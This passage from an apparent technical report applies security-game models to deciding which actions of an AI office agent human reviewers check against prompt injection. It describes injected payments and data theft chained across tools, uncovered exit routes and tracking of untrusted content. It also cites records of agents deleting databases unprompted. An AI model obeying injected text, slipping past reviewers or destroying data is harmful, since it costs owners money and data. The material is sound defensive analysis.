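An invented example shows why the best punishment can be hard to find. One auditor divides her time equally between two groups of records, so she detects a violation with probability 0.5. Before any punishment, an employee gains 1 from a missed violation and nothing from a detected one. The hospital loses 1 from a missed violation and ax from setting the punishment at x. The employee therefore expects to gain 0.5(1 − x) from snooping, which is positive until x reaches 1. If a = 0.3, the hospital loses 0.50 with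 no punishment, 0.77 with x = 0.9 and 0.30 with x = 1. A punishment slightly too weak to deter is the worst choice because the hospital loses from both the punishment and the violations.

For any fixed punishment, the problem is a linear program. Choosing the punishment and the audits together is harder because the hospital's payoff can fall and then rise again as the punishment x increases, as it does here. Blocki and colleagues give an algorithm that gets as close to the best policy as the defender wants, and its running time stays manageable as the number of targets grows. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors, each able to inspect only certain targets, and to a separate punishment for each target.

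A company could use these models to audit how its own staff use the office agent. It cannot choose a punishment level x for a stranger who injects a prompt, so x is zero in that case and the audit game reduces to the standard security game.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, which Das, Yu and Zhang published in April 2026, concerns people who may make false claims for money, such as applicants for a benefit. If claim k pays pay(k) and a false claim carries a penalty of pen(k), an audit probability of

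(pay(k) − u)/pen(k)

leaves a false claimant with an expected payoff of u. In one of the paper's examples, an honest low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. Lying pays 2 − 4p, so applicants tell the truth once p exceeds a quarter. At exactly a quarter, they are indifferent, and the agency's worst-case payoff is 0.25. With very slightly more auditing, it rises to almost 1.88.

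Das, Yu and Zhang also prove that a higher penalty never makes the agency worse off. If the penalty doubles, the agency can halve its audits without changing any applicant's incentives. In Virginia, a driver who evades a toll owes the toll plus a fee of up to $100. For a $5 toll with the maximum fee, a 4.8% chance of an audit is enough to make evasion cost more on average than paying the toll.

Their results assume that the penalty is at least as large as the payment. This requirement is weaker than it sounds because the penalty includes returning the money. The penalty corresponds to v + P in the deterrence formula, so an injected payment that a reviewer stops in time just meets the requirement, with P = 0. But a thief who gives up gets nothing, unlike a benefit applicant, who can still make an honest claim. If the cost of an attempt is ignored, the formula with P = 0 requires an audit of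 every payment.

The assumption fails when detection comes after the harm. A stranger who has already received the customer list keeps it and faces no penalty, so even auditing every email afterwards would not make the theft unprofitable.

### Discovery and repair

An attack can also be unprofitable because it costs too much to prepare. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a race to find a weakness. The attacker chooses a search effort a, which costs c_A per unit and finds the weakness at a rate of ra. The defender finds it at a rate of m and, if the attacker gets there first, repairs the system at a rate of μ. The chance of a break-in is ra/(ra + m), and a break-in lasts 1/μ on average. If the attacker gains v for each unit of time inside the system, the expected payoff is

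(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c_A·a.

The attacker's best effort is zero when m × μ is at least vr/c_A. A defender can meet this condition without punishing the attacker, by finding weaknesses faster, repairing break-ins faster, or both. In the paper's main example, v = 4 and r = c_A = 1, so m × μ has to reach 4. The defender starts with both rates at 1, which leaves a 50% chance of a break-in, and could deter the attacker by doubling both.

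Deterrence is much harder when attacks cost the attacker less. If the attacker's cost fell to a tenth, the product would have to reach 40, and each rate would have to rise to about 6.3. Discovery or repair would also have to cost the defender far less for deterrence to be the best choice. When a missed break-in costs the defender 8 per unit of time, deterrence is the best choice if one unit of discovery costs at most 1, or one unit of repair at most 0.25. If the attacker's cost fell to a tenth, those limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.0025.

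If neither discovery nor repair is cheap enough, the defender should accept some attacks. At the original attack cost, it should buy nothing extra when discovery costs at least 2 and repair at least 6. Between these extremes, it should pay for discovery, repair or some of each. The table gives the paper's predictions for one example of each outcome, at different prices.

| Extra investment | Chance of a break-in | Average time compromised per opportunity |
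|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Discovery only | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Repair only | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Both, with attacks continuing | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Enough to deter | 0 | 0 |

When the defender pays for both discovery and repair, and repair becomes cheaper, the best response is to buy more repair and less discovery. The product of the two rates stays the same, and so does the chance of a break-in, but each break-in ends sooner. In one comparison, a defender who could pay for faster repair had the same 58% chance of a break-in as one who could not, but the average time compromised fell from 0.58 to 0.25.

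This suits an attacker who keeps access to a system and profits from each day of it, such as someone who reads the company's email through a hijacked agent. It does not suit a single fraudulent payment, because the thief gains everything at once. Repairing the agent an hour later takes nothing away from the thief, though it may prevent the next theft. The rates and prices in Majumdar and Chavan's examples are illustrative and were not fitted to real attacks.

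Repeated testing can eventually remove every weakness if the list of N possible attacks is fixed, testers have a minimum chance ε > 0 of finding each remaining attack in every round, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. The chance that any attack remains after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. With 1,000 attacks and ε = 1%, 991 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of having removed them all.

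Defenders can remove attacks much faster when each repair covers a whole family of them. If testers find attacks at random from a list of 100, removing them one at a time, for example by blocking the exact wording of each injection, takes 519 rounds on average. If the 100 attacks form ten equal families and each repair removes a family, it takes an average of 29 rounds.

The list of possible attacks on an agent also keeps growing, since every new tool or longer conversation adds more. Testers may eventually deal with each particular attack while some other attack is always open, and a persistent attacker needs only one.

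### Many attackers and many copies

The best policy can change when several attackers act at once or one attacker plants several instructions. The next table gives the total loss from simultaneous attacks on the office agent when each attack uses a different tool and the reviewer checks two actions per task without stopping the others.

| Tools attacked | Always payment and shell | Optimal random policy for one attack |
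|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 10.00 | 6.23 |
| 3 | 12.00 | 9.35 |
| 4 | 12.00 | 12.47 |
| 5 | 12.00 | 14.47 |

Once attackers use four or five tools together, the fixed rule does better than randomizing. These attackers don't have to choose between tools, so randomizing cannot divert them, and the reviewer should focus on preventing the largest losses. If the program held all five actions until the reviewer had finished, and cancelled the task after any detection, an attacker who used every tool would gain nothing.

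*Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) proves that finding the best policy to commit to is NP-hard when the attacker can hit several targets, although a Nash equilibrium is still easy to compute. In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium policy gives the defender the same result as the best committed policy, so an owner who minimizes the worst case can still calculate a policy quickly.

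Having many attackers also weakens deterrence where it exists. Suppose 1,000 people apply for the benefit in Das, Yu and Zhang's example, half of them are entitled to the high payment, and the agency can audit 200. If everyone is honest, the agency can audit 40% of the 500 high claims, which makes lying unprofitable. If all 1,000 claim the high payment, it can audit only 20%, and lying becomes profitable. Both outcomes are stable, and the agency needs more than 250 audits to rule out the dishonest one.

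Many companies may run copies of the same agent, each with its own monitoring. *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Defender Security Games* finds that separate defenders often protect their own targets more than is good for the group. A defender that adds protection may only divert the attacker to a neighbour, who then adds protection too. With prompt injection, however, an attacker can send the same text to every company, so one company's extra checks don't divert attacks to the others. If 1,000 companies each receive the injection once and detect 99% of attacks, about ten attacks still succeed. Companies may then monitor too little, since each ignores how its detections help the others through shared repairs.

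*Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* (Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge, 2018) instead models several defenders who can guard the same targets but value them differently. For instance, a company and the supplier of its agent might both review the agent's payments. If each independently checks half of them, together they cover 75%, while a coordinated split would cover them all. The paper shows that an exact equilibrium between such defenders may not exist, but an approximate one always does when every defender prefers attacks to fail. It would be simpler for the company and its supplier to agree on who checks which payments.

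### Limiting losses without deterrence

The owner can still minimize the worst-case loss when no penalty is available, because the five-tool calculation never relied on deterrence.

Repetition changes what the owner should minimize. If an attacker keeps using one tool until a reviewer detects an attack, and the company then shuts that attacker out permanently, the expected loss from the series is v(1 − d)/d. Under the original policy, this loss is 4.53 for payments and 14.12 for file edits. Calendar attacks would continue indefinitely because nobody checks the calendar.

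The owner makes all five series cause the same loss, k, by setting each tool's coverage to v/(v + k). With two perfect checks per task, k is about 8.13.

| | Payment | Shell | Email | File edit | Calendar | Worst single attempt | Worst series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for single attempts | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0 | 3.12 | Unlimited |
| Policy for series | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 4.48 | 8.13 |

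The calendar now gets a check in one task out of five, because the harm from even a minor attack adds up if nobody ever notices it. The owner could instead keep the original policy and have someone read the calendar log once a week, which would end a long series of attacks without taking checks away from payments.

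## Chains of actions and uncertain losses

In the standard security game, the attacker hits one target, and only what happens at that target affects the result. An injected payment fits this model because a single call moves the money, but stealing information usually takes at least two calls, one to read it and one to send it out. The model also requires a loss figure for every tool, which the owner can only estimate.

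### Reading a secret and sending it out

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, divide this kind of theft into three steps. The agent reads planted text during an ordinary task, collects private data with one of its tools, and passes the data to a tool with network access. They examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They found that 1,062 tools (8.7%) and 370 servers (27.2%) could be part of such a chain. The theft can work even if no tool in the chain has a flaw, so an owner who assesses tools one at a time can miss the danger.

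According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud had been trying to combat abuse by sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and operating instructions, and said it would stop. To comply, an agent would have had to look up the data and then send it back.

Suppose a thief needs the office agent to read the customer list and then send it out by email, shell command or web request. If the defender checks the reading step with probability 0.6, 60% of these thefts fail, whichever route the thief picks. If the defender spreads the same coverage over the three sending routes, each gets 0.2 and only 20% of thefts fail. If the defender splits the coverage equally between the two steps, with 0.3 on reading and 0.1 on each route, 37% of thefts fail.

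This comparison assumes that covering a given share of calls takes the same number of checks at every step, but agents read far more than they send. The office agent might read customer records 300 times a day and send 20 messages by each of the three routes. Covering 60% of the reading would then take 180 checks a day, while covering 20% of the sending would take 12. Those 12 checks would stop only 4% of thefts if the owner used them on reading instead. With 36 checks on sending, the owner could stop 60% of thefts, the same share as with 180 checks on reading. Checking reads would take fewer checks for the same protection only if the agent read records fewer than 60 times a day.

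Reviewers probably also catch more at the sending step, because an outgoing message shows the data and the recipient together, while a request to open a customer record looks like routine work. But checking the reading step works even if the thief has found a way to send data out that the owner overlooked, such as the image address in EchoLeak.

### Minimum cuts

An *attack graph* maps the ways an attacker can reach a goal, with an arrow for each action that leads from one stage to the next. A *cut* is a set of actions that includes at least one action from every complete route to the goal. The *minimum cut* is the cut that takes the fewest resources to monitor, and standard algorithms find it quickly.

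Suppose the office agent has access to two secrets, the customer list and a password file. Each day it reads the list 300 times and the file five times, sends 40 emails, runs ten shell commands with network access and makes 400 web requests. Either secret can leave by email or shell command. The web tool accepts only short addresses, which can hold a password but not the customer list.

| Actions the owner checks | Checks per day for full coverage | Detection with 33 checks |
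|---|---|---|
| Reading either secret | 305 | 11% |
| All three exits | 450 | 7% |
| Emails, shell commands and password reads | 55 | 60% |

The last row is the minimum cut, which checks passwords where the agent reads them and the customer list where it leaves. If the program chooses actions without considering earlier events in the task, no other use of 33 checks guarantees more than 60% detection on every route. This follows from Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson's theorem relating minimum cuts to maximum flows.

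However, the owner's graph has to be accurate. If a thief can split the customer list across many web requests, the list has a third exit, and the cut that needs the fewest checks becomes the reading of both secrets, at 305 checks. An owner who kept the old policy would catch none of the thefts that used the new route.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* uses cuts to analyze an attack in which agents destroy data across a fleet of machines. The attack can arrive and spread in several ways, but on every route some software outside the model must authorize a harmful action. A reliable authorization gate at that point cuts all the routes, whereas blocking the ways the attack arrives or spreads takes two or three controls together. Protected offline backups are also a single cut, but they only keep the first deletions from becoming permanent or widespread.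 The paper adds that some cuts are much harder to enforce than others.

*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) analyses a spot-checking game called Cut-The-Rope. The defender does best by guarding a minimum cut, the smallest set of points that covers every route to the asset. On any single route, the best point to guard is the one nearest the asset. When an attacker steals data through an agent, the equivalent point is the last tool call before the data leaves.

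Researchers have also built Stackelberg games on attack graphs. *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (2019) describes one in which the defender adds decoy computers to a network and the attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, picks the best multistage plan. The defender chooses one fixed arrangement of decoys instead of randomizing among several, and the paper tests the game on a network of only 20 computers.

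Larger games are difficult to solve. *Multi-Stage Attack Graph Security Games* (Nguyen, Wright and colleagues, 2017) models both sides acting repeatedly under uncertainty, and uses rules of thumb and simulation to find good strategies. A review of the field in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes the defender's problem as often intractable.

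The owner of an office agent with two secrets and three exits doesn't need these methods but could still use decoys, such as a fake password file that no legitimate task would need to read.

### Damage that spreads between targets

Some chains run through the company's own records, as when a change to a supplier's bank details misdirects a later payment. Letchford and Vorobeychik (2012), in *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets*, model targets that depend on one another in this way. Each target i has its own worth, w(i), and damage can spread from one target to the next with some probability. An attack that affects target i with probability z(i) therefore causes an expected loss of

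z(1)w(1) + z(2)w(2) + … + z(n)w(n).

In general, these probabilities depend on the defences at every target, and the best policy is intractable to calculate. Letchford and Vorobeychik avoid this by assuming that only the defence at the first target matters and nothing stops the damage from spreading once the attacker is in. The defender can then add the expected later damage to each target's own loss and solve the ordinary game.

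In the five-tool example, a bad file edit causes a loss of 4. If half of such edits also misdirect a payment worth 10, the expected loss is 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. The original policy checks only 22% of edits, so an attack there would cause an average loss of 7.01. With the loss corrected to 9, the best policy checks 56% of edits and lowers the worst-case average loss to 3.98.

The assumption is plausible here because a reviewer who compares the misdirected payment with the company's records will find that they match. It would fail if reviewers phoned suppliers before paying, since they could then stop the payment even after a bad edit.

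Letchford and Vorobeychik prove that in some games, ignoring dependence between targets makes the defender's result worse than the best possible one by a factor that grows with the number of targets. But a defender can also get the links between targets wrong, especially in a large network. An agent with 50 tools has 2,450 possible links from one tool to another, so with an error rate of 1%, about 25 of them would be wrong. Letchford and Vorobeychik's model also includes accidental failures, and weights failures and attacks by how likely each is. This suits an agent better than treating its own mistakes as the work of an adversary.

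### Checking only what outside text influenced

An owner can avoid mapping every chain by recording where the agent's information came from. *Information-flow tracking* labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also labeled untrusted. CaMeL uses these labels to block tool calls, but an owner can also use them to choose which actions to review. Each target is then a consequential action that untrusted content influenced, whichever tool carries it out.

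In the experiments by Kolluri and colleagues, labels alone cut approvals by a third. Hiding untrusted text from the model that planned the work cut them further, from 32 to about 19. A second set of tests showed that the reduction depends on how far the untrusted label spreads. A browser agent had to post a comment or upvote a post on imitations of GitLab and Reddit, and needed between 1.0 and 3.7 approvals per test on average. Labels alone made little difference because the agent had seen strangers' posts, so every later click counted as untrusted. When the software hid the posts from the planning model, the agent needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The browser agent could do these tasks without reading the posts, but the office agent often has to read an email before acting on it.

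On the thousand-action day, 300 actions came from tasks that involved outside text, and checking only those lowered the worst case to 1.50. If finer labels showed that outside text had influenced only 90 of the 300, people could review all 90 and the worst case would fall to 1.00. If the agent instead read the inbox at the start of every task, all 1,000 actions would be labeled untrusted and the worst case would return to 2.56.

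A program that only looks for copied words will apply too few labels. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that unsafe behaviour can come from a text's influence as well as its content. For instance, a fake review might persuade the agent to order from a different supplier, even if none of the review's words appear in the order. Tracking influence more closely takes time. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many existing methods slow agents down substantially, and researchers still lack good rules for when a label can safely be dropped.

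*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines tracking with minimum cuts. Just before each tool call, it looks for routes from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect and finds the cut with the lowest total weight that blocks them. It cannot change calls the agent has already made, and it can rarely remove part of the new call safely, so it often has to block the whole call. A separate check compares the call's effects with what the user authorized.

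In tests on eight benchmarks, this defence had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in 76 of 79 comparisons. The agent lost at most three percentage points of task performance. Most of the security gain came from checking what the user had authorized, which suggests that owners should start with that check. An adaptive attacker failed on all 30 targets, but with so few targets the true success rate could be as high as 10%. The tested version could restore calls that the cut had blocked, so the paper's guarantee about cutting every known route does not fully cover it.

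Li and colleagues also explain why vetting a tool before installing it may not be enough. Two email tools can have identical code, but the written instructions for one tell the model to copy a password into the message. The difference may appear only when the agent is about to send something. Even then, Li and colleagues' search for copied secrets recognises common encodings but misses paraphrases, translations and secrets split into pieces. An owner who relies on labels should therefore also send reviewers a few randomly chosen unlabelled actions.

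### When a loss estimate is wrong

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2017) note in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* that a computed strategy can be only as good as the game it is based on. Suppose the office agent's owner really loses 12 from a leaked email, instead of 6. The original policy covers 48% of emails, so an attack there causes an average loss of 6.23. With the correct figure, the owner would cover 70% of emails, and the worst-case average loss would be 3.58.

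Overestimating the loss from email does much less harm than underestimating it. An owner who plans for a loss of 12 when the true loss is 6 has a worst case of 3.58 instead of 3.12. The extra coverage for email takes only a little from each of the other tools. If the owner underestimates the loss, email is left exposed and the attacker will choose it.

*Regret* here means the worst-case loss under the chosen policy minus the worst-case loss under the best policy for the true figures. A *minimax regret* policy minimizes the largest possible regret. The table compares four policies for an owner who knows only that a leaked email causes a loss between 6 and 12.

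| Policy | Email coverage | Worst case if the loss is 6 | Worst case if the loss is 12 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for 6 | 0.48 | 3.12 | 6.23 | 2.65 |
| Plan for 9 | 0.62 | 3.41 | 4.55 | 0.97 |
| Plan for 12 | 0.70 | 3.58 | 3.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimax regret | 0.67 | 3.51 | 3.98 | 0.40 |

Planning for the midpoint is worse than planning for the top of the range. The minimax regret policy has the smallest possible regret, but planning for 12 comes close and needs no new method. Raising every estimate by the same proportion would not change the coverage, which depends only on the relative sizes of the losses.

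For zero-sum games, *Sensor Scheduling in Intrusion Detection Games with Uncertain Payoffs* (2025) proves that the regret from using estimates is at most twice the largest error in any payoff. In this example, that limit is 12 and the actual regret is 2.65.

### Uncertainty about what the attacker wants

Outside zero-sum games, the defender also has to estimate the attacker's payoffs. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) lets the defender give a range for each payoff. For any coverage, the method finds the targets that could be the attacker's best choice under some payoffs within the ranges. The defender then picks the coverage that gives the best result if the attacker hits whichever of those targets is worst for the defender. A search over possible values of this worst-case result solves the problem quickly, even for large games.

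In the Coast Guard example, coverage of about 50% keeps the attacker at target 2 if they would gain up to 5 from an unguarded target 1, and it leaves the defender with about 1.5. If that gain could be as high as 6, the defender would need 54% coverage and be left with only 0.85, less than the 1.16 from the maximin policy. Estimating the attacker's payoffs therefore helps only if the range is fairly narrow, with an upper end below 5.5 in this case.

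A worst-case policy can also waste effort on a target that guards hardly protect. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with one guard and very uncertain attacker payoffs. If a target is attacked, having a guard there raises the defender's payoff from −7 to −6 at target 1, from −6 to 5 at target 2, and from −5 to 3 at target 3.

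The maximin policy always guards target 1 because that target has the lowest payoff when unguarded. This guarantees the defender at least −6, but if the attacker wants target 2, the defender gets −6 when a better policy could have earned 5, so the largest regret is 11. The minimax regret policy divides coverage across the three targets as 0.34, 0.44 and 0.22, which reduces the largest regret to 6.2. Its worst case is −6.66, only 0.66 below the maximin guarantee.

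Nguyen and colleagues also study which payoffs to ask experts about. Their program chooses questions, such as whether an attack is worth more than 5 to the attacker, by how much the answers should reduce the largest regret. In simulations, this reduced regret faster than asking about targets at random. The office agent's owner can apply the same principle without the program. The best policy leaves the calendar unchecked whether the loss from a bad entry is 1 or 3, so the owner's time is better spent finding out how large the loss from a leaked email would be.

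### Sources for loss estimates

Permissions are the easiest place to start when estimating losses because they limit what an attack can do. An owner can list which files each tool can reach, how many customer records it can return and how much money it can move. These limits usually overstate the likely loss, but overestimating is less harmful than underestimating. Some limits can replace an estimate. For example, if the bank refuses any payment above $10,000 from the agent's account, one fraudulent payment can cost at most $10,000. The owner should also assess the permissions of tools in combination, since a file reader and an email tool together allow a theft that neither allows alone.

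Red-teaming, in which testers attack the agent on purpose, shows how much of that potential harm an attacker can cause. If testers can get the agent to email one customer record but never the whole list, the owner can lower the estimate, provided the testers could adapt their attacks. Tests provide little information about what happens after a leak, such as legal costs or lost customers, so the owner still needs advice from lawyers and accountants. Kim and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to learn how attackers behave from limited red-team data.

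Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. These records can help an owner estimate losses such as the cost of restoring a deleted database, which does not depend on why the agent deleted it. They cannot show which tool an attacker would choose, and small incidents probably go unreported more often than large ones. Cyera also sells security software, so it has an interest in publicizing such cases.

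### New tools, permissions and models

Even good loss estimates go out of date. Suppose the office agent gets a new tool for exporting sales records, and an unchecked attack through it causes a loss of 9. Until the owner recalculates the policy, the tool has no coverage and the worst-case loss is 9. Recalculating with the same two checks per task lowers it to 3.99. The program should therefore block a new tool, or send all its actions to a reviewer, until someone has estimated the loss.

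A new permission can have the same effect without adding a tool. If the email tool gains access to another department's files, the loss from an attack might rise from 6 to 12, as in the earlier example with the wrong loss estimate. Each night, a program can compare the agent's permissions with those the owner used for the estimates and report any change.

Model updates are less visible. Suppose tests show that the agent obeys injected payment instructions only half the time but always obeys injected instructions for its other tools. The owner might then count a payment attack as a loss of 5 instead of 10 and cover only 46% of payments. If an update made the agent obey every time, the average loss from a payment attack would be 5.39, compared with 3.12 under the original policy. An owner who does not want to repeat the tests after every update should assume in the calculation that the agent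 always obeys injected instructions.

Network defenders face similar changes. *Catch Me if You Can* (2023) studies where to place decoys in networks that use Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. These networks can have hundreds of thousands of nodes and change constantly. The best plan for a fixed network performed poorly once the network changed, but a plan based on several representative versions of the network was close to optimal. An agent's owner could test a policy against the permissions and workloads of several past weeks instead of only the current week's.

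### Rare extreme losses

An average can hide a rare but extreme loss. Suppose 99 leaked emails in 100 each cause a loss of 5, and the other causes a loss of 105 because it contains the company's entire customer database. The average loss is still 6, so the standard calculation covers 48% of emails as before. Each attack then has about a 0.5% chance of causing the extreme loss, and 100 such attacks have a 41% chance of causing it at least once. The average is therefore an inadequate measure of risk for a company that could not survive a loss of 105.

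The attack on Cline was of this kind. An owner estimating the harm that a bot for sorting incoming reports could cause would probably have thought of mislabelled reports, not a tampered package with about 4,000 downloads. Kim and colleagues list making oversight reflect such extreme risks, rather than average error, among the main challenges in applying security games to AI.

One remedy is to use the average of the worst 5% of outcomes as the loss figure, a measure common in finance. For email this is 25. If the other tools' losses do not vary, the owner would review 84% of emails, and the chance of an extreme loss would fall to about 0.16% per attack. The average loss from a payment attack would rise from 3.12 to 3.88 because the owner would review fewer payments. But an owner who knows which file causes the extreme loss can keep it out of the agent's reach, which removes the risk without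 using any reviews.
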